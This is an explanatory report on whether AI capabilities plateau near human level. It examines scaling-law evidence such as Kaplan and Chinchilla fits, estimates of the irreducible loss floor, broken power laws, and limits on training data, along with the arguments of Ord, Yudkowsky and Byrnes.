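# Do learned AI capabilities level off near human level? The evidence from scaling curves

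## What a plateau at human level would look like on a curve

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers build one in two stages. During pre-training, the network processes an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people, and estimates what comes next at every point. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. Post-training trains the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and, in recent systems, work through problems at length. Most of a model's knowledge of law, chemistry or cooking comes from pre-training, and so from human writing.

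Some researchers think a system that learns by predicting what people wrote might stop improving, at least for a while, once it is about as good as people. Others think the human level is an arbitrary point and that training will take the system past it. Both groups argue from scaling curves, which are easy to misread because a curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to human ability.

### Loss, compute and scaling laws

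Models process text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of the true token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is the average surprisal over a long stretch of text, and lower is better. If a model gives three successive true tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/100, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61 nats, and the loss over the three is 2.23. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 9.3, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among about nine equally likely tokens.

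Loss falls as developers spend more on training. They usually count the spending as compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run (FLOP, for floating-point operations). A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to such results, giving loss or some other score as a function of compute, model size or the amount of data. The simplest kind is a power law:

loss = A × C^(−α)

where C is compute and A and α are constants that come out of the fit. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(loss) = log A − α log C, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. So a power law looks straight on log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it.

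The exponent α is usually small. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That implies an α of about 0.05. The table below uses his ratio, but the other numbers are invented.

| Compute (relative) | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1 | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
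| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 10^6 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 10^12 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 10^18 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 0.38 |

With no floor, the loss in each row is half the loss in the row above, so the line drops by the same distance each time on log-log axes. With a floor, the ratio between successive rows rises from 0.63 to 0.70 to 0.79, and the line bends towards the horizontal. The column with a floor follows the formula loss = E + A × C^(−α), where E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which the loss approaches as resources grow without limit. The excess loss, which is the distance above the floor, still follows a power law, so plotting it alone gives a straight line.

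On ordinary axes, even the column with no floor looks like a plateau, because successive equal multiplications of compute produce falls of 2, then 1, then 0.5. Returns diminish from the start. A floor adds a gradual bend that the formula already contains. A knee is a lasting bend after which the same increase in resources yields clearly less improvement than the earlier trend implied. For example, halving the excess might take a million times the compute before the knee and a billion times after it. A curve supports a human-level plateau only if it has a knee, or stops improving outright, near human performance.

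### Why the floor is not the human level

The entropy rate of text, the loss a human predictor would score, and the constant E that sets the floor of a fitted curve are three different quantities. The floor therefore does not show where a model has caught up with the people who wrote the text.

The entropy rate is the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor, one that knows everything the preceding text reveals. For example, a novelist could have named a dog Rex or Biscuit, and no predictor, however intelligent, can be sure which before the name appears. A predictor's expected loss equals the entropy rate plus a penalty for how far its probabilities are from the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This penalty is never negative, so no person or machine can beat the entropy rate on average.

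A person who bets on the next token after reading the text so far also incurs this penalty, so human loss is above the entropy rate, by an amount that has to be measured experimentally. Suppose a person in the invented example has a loss of 2.5, where the floor is 1. The curve reaches 2.5 at a million units of compute and keeps falling, and nothing in the formula changes at that point. Human prediction loss is a poor measure of general human ability, because people write much better than they predict. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that predicting text is harder than writing it.

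Researchers estimate E by training models of several sizes, measuring their losses, and solving for the values of E, A and α that fit best. The fitted E is the loss that family of models seems to be heading towards on that kind of text, provided the trend keeps its shape. It is not measured from ideal predictors or people, and it can be higher than the entropy rate. For example, if a page prints two 200-digit numbers and then their product, an ideal predictor would predict every digit of the product with certainty from the two numbers, but a real network that has to produce the digits with no room for working would get most of them wrong. E can also be wrong, because it extrapolates far beyond the data, and a slightly different choice of formula can change it.

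### Whose level, and which curve

A claim that AI capabilities level off at human level has to specify whether that means the level of the average person, a trained expert, or the best person alive at the task. These levels are far apart on a specialist exam or in chess, so a curve that flattened at the level of the average adult would be a very different finding from one that flattened at the level of the world champion. Pre-training text doesn't represent a single level either. It includes both careless and excellent writing, and a prompt can steer a model towards either.

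A claim that AI capabilities plateau at human level also has to specify which curve flattens. Loss against compute is the cleanest measurement, but the furthest from what people care about. Test scores are closer, but a percentage score has to flatten eventually because it cannot pass 100. In a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord described how image recognition went from handwritten digits to colour photographs to harder tests still. He said that scores on each test started at a few percent and ended near the maximum, and that nobody could say how many more tests lay ahead. When scores can no longer separate better systems from worse ones, the test is saturated, and the flat line at the top reflects the limit of the test.

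Scores can also stall at a lower level. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, counted himself among those who expect language models to level off before they can transform the world. He declined to argue for that view there, and in June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau". He had meant that the models will always be bad at certain important things, however much they improve at others. He compared them to chess engines, which get stronger with every release but would still "plateau" at 50% on an exam made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. His claim is about missing skills, and the level at which the score stalls depends on the mix of questions, not on how well people do.

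The curve most people picture when they talk about AI progress plots ability over calendar time. Its slope depends on how much ability a given amount of compute adds and how quickly developers add compute. Suppose ability rises by one step for every tenfold increase in compute. If those increases slow from one every year to one every two years, the slope of the calendar curve halves, while the scaling curve doesn't change. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he sees reason to expect a bend of roughly this sort around 2030. Companies have increased their compute partly by spending more and partly by taking over chip production that used to serve phones and other products, and neither source can keep growing at the same rate. Such a bend could easily coincide with human-level performance on some task without being connected to it.

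### The claim and its rivals

The older expectation is that AI will pass through the human range quickly and without a pause. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord attributes this view to Yudkowsky. The argument is that human abilities occupy a fairly narrow band with nothing special about it, so capabilities that are accelerating when they reach the band will pass through it very quickly. Game-playing programs of the 2010s fit this expectation. They learned by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and is rewarded for results, so a Go program was rewarded for winning even if no human would have found its moves.

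Ord thinks the analogy fails for language models. They learn by imitating data that people made, so for them there is "something very special about the human range of abilities", which is the level of all the text they train on. Training on this text rapidly raises their capabilities towards human level, where they may then plateau. A model could still know more subjects at once than any person and write faster, but he thinks models might not exceed the best humans in each area "without some new approach". In a milder outcome he describes, developers move to other kinds of training and continue beyond human level, but at the slower speeds of earlier AI progress, which would put a kink in the learning curve. He presents both outcomes as possibilities, and gives no date and no figure for how much slower progress would be.

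A fuller version of the reasoning, in circulation since 2023, is based on emulation. A pre-trained model can draft a contract because it emulates people who draft contracts. As the emulation improves, the drafts get closer to what a good lawyer would have written, and a perfect emulation of a good lawyer is exactly as good as the lawyer. On this view, progress should slow somewhere near peak human performance, so it is a mistake in principle to extrapolate the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, three successive OpenAI models, far into superhuman territory. The argument covers only skills that a model learns from its training text. It does not apply to how well the training process itself learns a language or picks up a pattern, because the quality of human writing does not limit that ability.

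The emulation argument also allows two ways for a model to exceed human level. One is scaffolding, which is software that prompts the model, passes its outputs to other tools and splits long jobs into steps. The other is finetuning, which is further training towards some measure of success that need not be resemblance to a person. RL applied to a language model is finetuning of this kind.

A decent objection to all this is that not all training text records human thought. Some of it is the output of computer programs, such as statistical tables, and a model that predicts those well is already doing something no unaided person can. More generally, to predict writers perfectly, a system would need a model of the writers and of the world they describe, which might amount to more than any of them knew. Defenders of the emulation argument can grant this and still claim that the trend line breaks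 near human level, because the mechanism that had been driving it stops working and the replacements are probably slower. That seems a fair answer, but it replaces the claim of a ceiling with the weaker claim of a kink in the curve, and a kink of unstated size somewhere near human level is hard to refute.

Ord has shifted emphasis since 2024. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the pre-training curve seemed to have kinked already, between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute and, according to press reports, disappointed its makers. He added that performance is difficult to measure and that not everyone agrees. Even if he is right, the cause is uncertain, because a shortage of good training text would produce the same kink as a ceiling at human level.

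By July 2026, Ord was neither repeating the plateau claim nor withdrawing it. Instead, he distinguished between two kinds of skill when speaking to 80,000 Hours. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem over and over while a checker marks each answer, and he can see how that leads to superhuman performance. For nearly everything else, he said, "there's not that much of a theory of the case" for how models would get there. An AI that learned to run a café by the same method would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones along the way. Some habits do transfer from the checkable subjects, such as stopping to verify a step. Developers also use one language model to grade another's answers, though Ord suspects that this partly trains models to give answers that are hard to fault. This seems to be a narrower version of the 2024 position, in which the human level may still hold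 models back, but mainly in skills that can't be checked automatically. It is also easier to test, because it predicts that progress will differ between the two groups of skills.

### What hangs on the answer

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine beyond human ability designs a better machine, which then designs a better one still. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (David Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument's premises, including that human-level AI will come from an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.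 If this argument about emulation is right, imitating human text is not extendible either, and a language model could reach human level without providing a way to go further. An intelligence explosion would then need some other method. Reinforcement learning (RL) is an obvious candidate, and large numbers of human-level systems doing research might find more, so a plateau in imitation training would weaken the argument for an explosion but not refute it.

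Ord and Yudkowsky make claims about ability over time, so the entries below for loss and test scores are inferences from their positions. These inferences assume a test on which it is possible to score higher than the best human. No view in the table requires the loss curve to bend at the level a human predictor reaches, so a smooth loss curve cannot show which view is correct.

| View | Loss against compute | Test score against compute | Ability over calendar time |
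|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau (Ord) | Falls smoothly towards the floor | Levels off near the best humans, short of the maximum | Flat near the best humans until a new approach arrives |
| Kink (Ord; the emulation argument) | Falls smoothly towards the floor | Slows near the best humans, then climbs again under other training | Keeps rising past the best humans, more slowly |
| Nothing special (Yudkowsky) | Falls smoothly towards the floor | Passes the best humans at full speed, flattens only near the maximum | Crosses the whole human range in a short time |
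| Missing skills (Byrnes) | No particular prediction | Sticks wherever the questions start to need the missing skills | Some abilities keep rising, others stay poor |

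## Prediction loss on text as models grow

None of these views depends on the loss curve bending at human level, but a bend there would still be surprising. Loss is a good place to look for one because researchers have measured it over many orders of magnitude of compute and it isn't capped by a maximum score.

### The first power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models since. The training text was WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The smallest model had 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, here leaving out the ones that encode the vocabulary) and the largest had 1.5 billion. Training sets ranged from 22 million tokens to nearly the whole collection. When only one resource was in short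 supply, loss followed a simple power law in that resource:

loss = (N₀ / N)^0.076, for N parameters

loss = (D₀ / D)^0.095, for D training tokens

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050, for compute C, using the best model size for each budget

The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ depend on how the text is cut into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. The exponents show how slowly loss falls. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29%, and a million times cuts it by about half, which matches Ord's figure.

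The law relating loss to compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw "no signs of deviation" at the upper end. The network's proportions hardly affected loss. Loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with loss on WebText2, although the models had trained only on WebText2. Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually, because text has a non-zero entropy rate, and guessed that it would end several orders of magnitude further on.

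The largest model in these first curves was about the size of GPT-2, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes as "barely coherent". The curves therefore end well before the point where they might level off near human level.

### A formula with a floor

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted a formula with a floor:

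loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here E is 1.69, A is 406.4 and B is 410.7. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. Both terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training text grow, so the loss approaches E.

The formula changed how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the network. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every length of training, which made short runs perform worse than they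 could have.

By 2022 developers were training very large models, including DeepMind's Gopher, on only about 300 billion tokens. To test the new formula, Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly Gopher's compute to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more text. The losses below come from putting each model's size and amount of training data into the formula.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss from the formula |
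|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on all 19 text collections in one comparison, and it scored 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. According to the formula, if developers had kept enlarging models while training on only 300 billion tokens, the data penalty would have stayed at 0.25 and the loss could not have fallen below 1.94 at any model size. An observer could easily have mistaken that plateau for a limit on language models, when the cause was the fixed amount of training data.

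If a developer always splits compute in the best way, the two penalties combine into a single power law for the excess loss, with an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the excess. This is compatible with the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for total loss. At a loss of 2.5, removing 30% of the excess lowers the total by about 10%, close to the drop their exponent implies. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, the same step lowers the total by less than 4%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents, and nearly all the studies that left out the floor got about 0.05.

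Later measurements show that the straight line of 2020 bends. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits curves to the smaller members of Pythia, a public family of language models, and extrapolates to the larger ones. A power law without a floor predicted a loss half a nat too low for the model with 12 billion parameters. Adding a floor cut the curves' average prediction error on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 22% to 6%. Hoffmann and colleagues had also noticed slight curvature in their frontier, because straight lines through its first, middle and last thirds gave different predictions. This curvature looks like the gradual bend that a floor produces, so it doesn't take a sudden bend to explain it.

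The exponents also vary with the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the same formula to C4, another collection of web pages, constrains the two exponents to be equal, and gets 0.353 for both.

### Forecasts tested on larger runs

A formula with five adjustable constants can fit old data well and still fail on the next model, so forecasting a run before it finishes is a better test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one such forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained by the same methods with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It then predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training set, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

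GPT-4 reached human level on many exams. On a simulated bar exam, it scored in about the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in about the bottom 10%. GPT-4's loss still matched the value predicted from a curve fitted to far weaker models. This evidence covers only one training run and one kind of text, and OpenAI did not report the compute used or the size of the prediction error.

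Marin, a team that publishes its models and training recipes, ran a more open test. In 2026 it released Delphi, a series of language models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to the model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, using 300 times less compute than the training run. That model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, and its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

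Marin also preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a second run at 10^23 FLOP (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The model was a mixture-of-experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. According to a summary published with the post, the loss was lower than forecast. This is thin evidence against a plateau, which would have made the loss higher than forecast.

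Other researchers' forecasts have been less accurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on the original data. The formula fits the whole dataset well, but when it is fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and unreliable when derived from small models. Marin's forecasts were probably accurate in large part because it used a fixed recipe for choosing settings at each scale. A run elsewhere that misses its forecast may have had poor settings, so a miss alone isn't good evidence of a knee.

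The bigger limitation is that these curves stop at too little compute to show a bend that appears only at the scale of today's leading models. Marin's 2026 curve ends at a third of the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Other recent curves end at even less compute. *Skaling* (2026) compares several loss formulas on 404 runs of up to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, plus seven larger ones, and the four mixture-of-experts runs in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reach between 1 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

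Most of the available evidence on those models comes from summaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the scaling relationship has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, up to current frontier systems, and that it may break down beyond them. It also describes GPT-4.5's technical improvements as consistent with scaling laws, although OpenAI discontinued the model. If that is right, the pre-training loss curve did not have the kink that Ord suggested between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the disappointment was about how useful the improvement was for its cost. This would be easier to judge with the curve itself.

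### What sets the slope

Nobody has a complete theory of why these power laws exist, but there is now a fairly good account of how loss falls as training text increases. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent of that decline from two measurable properties of text.

The first property is how much extra context helps. The next token is easier to predict from the previous 20 tokens than from the previous 10. With n previous tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds the entropy rate by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). The second property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For tokens that are n positions apart, its strength is proportional to n^(−β).

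A model can learn a link only if the link stands out from chance patterns in the training set. With P training tokens, the chance patterns have a strength of about P^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the greatest distance at which the model can use context:

n* = P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance well, most of its excess loss comes from text beyond it. The excess is then proportional to (n*)^(−γ), and therefore to P^(−γ/(2β)).

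On WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, which predicts an exponent of 0.141. On TinyStories, which consists of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which predicts 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models from scratch on different amounts of each dataset. They did not adjust the theory to fit the resulting curves, and the exponents they measured agreed with its predictions, within the margins of error, over most of the range they fitted.

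On this account, more text lets a model use slightly more distant context. In WikiText, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.7 times as much text and removes about 17% of the excess loss. Neither γ nor β measures how clever the writers were or how well a person would predict their words. A model's loss could fall below the human figure, wherever experiments put it, without changing either exponent, so the theory gives no reason to expect the curve to bend there.

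The theory does allow the loss curve to bend in other places. In WikiText, the links between tokens weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first rate because even their largest training sets let models use only a few tens of tokens of context. With enough training text for models to use longer context, the same formula would give a different exponent, and the loss curve would bend because of the structure of Wikipedia articles. They have not tested the theory on trillions of tokens or on contexts of 100,000 tokens, so applying it to frontier models is an extrapolation.

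Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives a similar power law from word frequencies. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so a few words are very common and a great many are rare. Dębowski illustrates the effect on loss with an artificial text in which every token names a numbered fact and gives its value, 0 or 1. The value is unpredictable the first time a fact appears and certain afterwards. Common facts appear early and rarer ones keep arriving, so the loss falls along a power law with no point at which the trend changes.

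The numbers in this second approach are less convincing. One derivation that Dębowski reviews gives a data exponent of about 0.2, while Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. He thinks that theory probably can't explain all the variation between studies, and notes that nobody seems to have derived the law for compute yet.

Loss also scales smoothly on particle physics data, which no human wrote. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small training runs on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The law predicted the losses of five larger models, which used up to 113 times as much compute, with an average error of 0.26%. Because this smoothness appears in data that has no human level, smooth scaling on text is weak evidence either way about whether capabilities level off near human level.

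### Breaks that smaller runs would miss

Sceptics of extrapolation have a good reply, which is that a curve can be straight for a long way and then bend. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Caballero and colleagues, provides a formula for such curves. It joins several power-law segments, each with its own slope, and the joins can be gradual or sharp. With a single break it is:

loss = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

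Here x is the resource, a is the floor, b sets the scale, d is the position of the break, and f sets how gradual the break is. When x is far below d, the last bracket is almost exactly 1, so the excess loss follows an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁, so a negative c₁ gives a knee.

A developer could stop one order of magnitude short of a severe knee and see no sign of it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the exponent drops from 0.15 to 0.05, so c₁ is −0.1, and the break is gradual, with f equal to 1. At a tenth of the break's compute, the bracketed term raises the excess loss by only about 1%. If the excess is one nat, that is 0.01 nats, which is less than the variation of about 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues found between runs that differed only in their random starting point. With a sharper break, where f is 0.25, the increase is thousands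 of times smaller.

Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates well and usually needs few breaks. But with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence for the formula, and it can't locate a break that the data show no sign of. Even without breaks, the error band around a forecast widens as the forecast moves farther from the fitted runs, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows, and having to estimate the floor widens it more.

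The possibility of a hidden break is not evidence for one at human level. The compute curve that Kaplan and colleagues published had a visible lump where one-layer networks gave way to two-layer networks, and they left the one-layer networks out of the fit. The cause of any future bend would need similar investigation before anyone could attribute it to models reaching human ability.

### Running out of text

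The most likely cause of a flat loss curve in the near future is a shortage of training text. Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for training on the same text several times. It projects with 80% confidence that developers will have used the whole stock by some point between 2026 and 2032. The stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP if developers divide compute between model size and training text in the Chinchilla proportions.

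Developers could then continue enlarging the models on the same text. Epoch AI calculated the effect using the Chinchilla formula and a dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens. The size penalty keeps shrinking but the data penalty stays the same, so the gains level off after the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the loss stops falling about 0.04 nats above the floor because of the remaining data penalty.

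Real training may go worse than this because the Chinchilla formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a formula in which every finite dataset has a best model size. Past that size, loss rises even with unlimited compute. The lowest achievable loss stays above the true floor and approaches it only as the dataset grows.

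This plateau depends on how much people have written, not on how able they are. If they had written ten times as much text of the same quality, the remaining data penalty would be about half as large and the plateau would be lower. If imitating people instead limited models to human ability, test scores would stall while loss kept falling, and more text of the same quality would not raise the scores. Epoch AI doesn't expect the shortage of text to stop progress. It expects that, with enough investment, some of the alternatives it lists will work, which are machine-generated text, other kinds of data and more efficient learning.

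## Estimates of the lowest loss any model could reach

The 0.04 nats that a shortage of text would leave above the lowest possible loss is less precise than it sounds, because the lowest possible loss is an estimate. No published loss curve reaches it, so researchers either extend a fitted formula far past the data or estimate the remaining unpredictability of English from how well people and models predict it. The results differ enough to change conclusions drawn from the loss curves about how much models can still learn from text.

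### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose the visitor in a certain kind of story always asks for a drink, tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%. A model that predicts the drink with those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 nats on that word, which is the entropy of the choice. A model that gives each drink 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that is too sure of tea, at 95%, has a loss of 0.93. The amounts above 0.61 (0.08 and 0.32) are the Kullback–Leibler divergences, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities.

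Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI applied this split between entropy and divergence to scaling laws in 2020. They interpreted the constant E in a fitted formula as the entropy of the data, and the shrinking power-law part as the model's divergence from the data. Entropy is a natural interpretation of E because more compute can't change it, but E equals the entropy only if the divergence goes to zero for the kind of model in question.

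The fitted floor may be higher than the entropy rate of text. Suppose a family of models can see only the previous token. With more training text, their loss would fall smoothly towards a constant, and the fitted floor would look plausible even though it was far too high. A reader who can see the whole page has much more information for predicting the next token. Transformers have a milder version of this problem. Kaplan and colleagues trained on windows of 1,024 tokens, roughly 4,400 characters, and averaged the loss over every position. The first few positions have almost no context, so even an ideal predictor would do badly there, and its average loss would be above the entropy rate. The architecture can also raise the floor, as with the network that can't multiply long numbers without room for intermediate steps.

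The choice of tokens also changes the number. If a tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, there are fewer predictions and each one is harder, so the loss per token rises even though the text is the same. Some collections of text are also easier to predict than others. E is therefore the average unpredictability of one collection of text, for one tokenizer and one context length, plus any divergence that this type of network can never remove.

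### Two trends that cross

The 2020 power laws had no constant term, so Kaplan and colleagues could not get the lowest possible loss directly from them. They instead inferred a possible value from a contradiction between two of their trends.

Their recipe put most extra compute into larger models, so the amount of training text grew slowly. With C in petaflop-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP), it was:

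training tokens = 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26

Loss can't fall below a limit set by the amount of training text, and this limit shrinks as the number of tokens to the power −0.095. Combined with the relation between tokens and compute (C), this gives a limit that falls only as about C^(−0.025), which Kaplan and colleagues rounded to C^(−0.03). Their compute law has the loss starting above this limit but falling twice as fast, as C^(−0.050), so the two lines eventually cross. Past that point, the compute law predicts a loss below the limit set by the data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the lines cross at about 10^4 petaflop-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token.

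They concluded that at least one of the laws fails by then. They also conjectured that models at the crossing may have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language data. If so, 1.7 nats is a rough estimate of the entropy of text per token, and the loss should level off at or before that value.

They warned that the numbers could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction. Both lines are shallow and have similar slopes, so a small change to either moves the crossing point a long way. With the relation for training text given above, the lines cross at about 1.1 × 10^5 petaflop-days and 1.49 nats. An appendix gives a slightly different relation, 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27, which moves the crossing to about 1.1 × 10^4 petaflop-days and 1.67 nats.

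In 2020 the crossing was, in their words, "still many orders of magnitude away", but the largest training runs have since passed it. The crossing is at ten thousand petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla used about two-thirds of that in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some 23 times as much as the crossing. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 44 times as much. Both GPT-4 and Llama 3 are also beyond the upper end of the error range.

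GPT-4's loss matched a forecast from a curve that was still falling. That is hard to reconcile with models reaching their best possible performance near the crossing, because GPT-4 should then have been no better than a model with a twentieth of its compute. This isn't a clean test, since the loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code and not on web text. The weaker part of the conjecture, that text has an entropy of roughly 1.7 nats per token, is still open, because the developers of the largest models have not published losses on the text that Kaplan and colleagues used.

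The contradiction came mostly from how compute was divided between model size and training text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that training text should grow as fast as the model. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the data limit falls as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the loss predicted by the compute law, and the crossing moves beyond 10^30 petaflop-days. A proper recalculation would refit the compute law too, but the original crossing seems to mark where one way of spending compute would run short of data, and to have little to do with how much information text contains.

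### One dataset, several floors

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a loss floor of 1.69 nats. Its closeness to the 1.7 estimated two years earlier is probably a coincidence, because the two teams used different text and different tokenizers, and later reanalysis did not support the 1.69 figure.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit. DeepMind had not released the data, so they took it from a scatter plot in the original paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. The colour scale has 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240 runs. They estimated the lowest reachable loss at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

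They traced the difference to two mistakes. The published exponent for training data, 0.28, is a rounded version of 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens the rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13%. More seriously, the original fitting program averaged its errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the errors look so small that the program stopped searching too early. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The refitted formula also gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla based on two other methods. The original formula implied about 70.

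Estimates of the floor changed again in 2026. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a different method, which finds the best model size without estimating a floor. But an appendix gives estimates of the floor from a check of the team's fitting software on 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10^21 FLOP. Minimising squared errors gives a floor of 1.905, and minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the loss gives 1.893. The Huber method, which gives less weight to runs that fit badly, gives 1.827, close to the 2024 value. Most of the gap between 1.82 and 1.91 therefore seems to come from how each method treats a few badly fitting runs.

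Each fit implies a different excess loss for Chinchilla itself. The table puts 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens into each formula.

| Fit | Data exponent | Floor | Chinchilla's excess loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 0.28 | 1.69 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 2022, unrounded | 0.285 | 1.69 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| 2024 refit | 0.37 | 1.82 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| 2026, Huber | 0.41 | 1.83 | 0.15 | 1.98 |
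| 2026, squared error in log loss | 0.44 | 1.89 | 0.12 | 2.01 |
| 2026, squared error | 0.46 | 1.91 | 0.12 | 2.02 |

The fits agree on the total loss to within about 5%, but the excess loss in the last row is half that in the first. The second column shows how this happens. Over the range where researchers have data, a curve that falls slowly towards a low floor can look almost the same as one that falls quickly towards a higher floor, so raising the exponent and the floor together barely affects the fit.

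The choice of estimate matters a great deal outside that range. Reaching a loss of 1.85 on this text would take about ten times Chinchilla's compute with the unrounded 2022 constants and about 6,000 times with the 2024 constants. If the floor is 1.91, no amount of compute would be enough. When human text runs out, loss would level off about 0.04 nats above the floor with the 2022 constants and about 0.01 nats above it with the 2024 constants.

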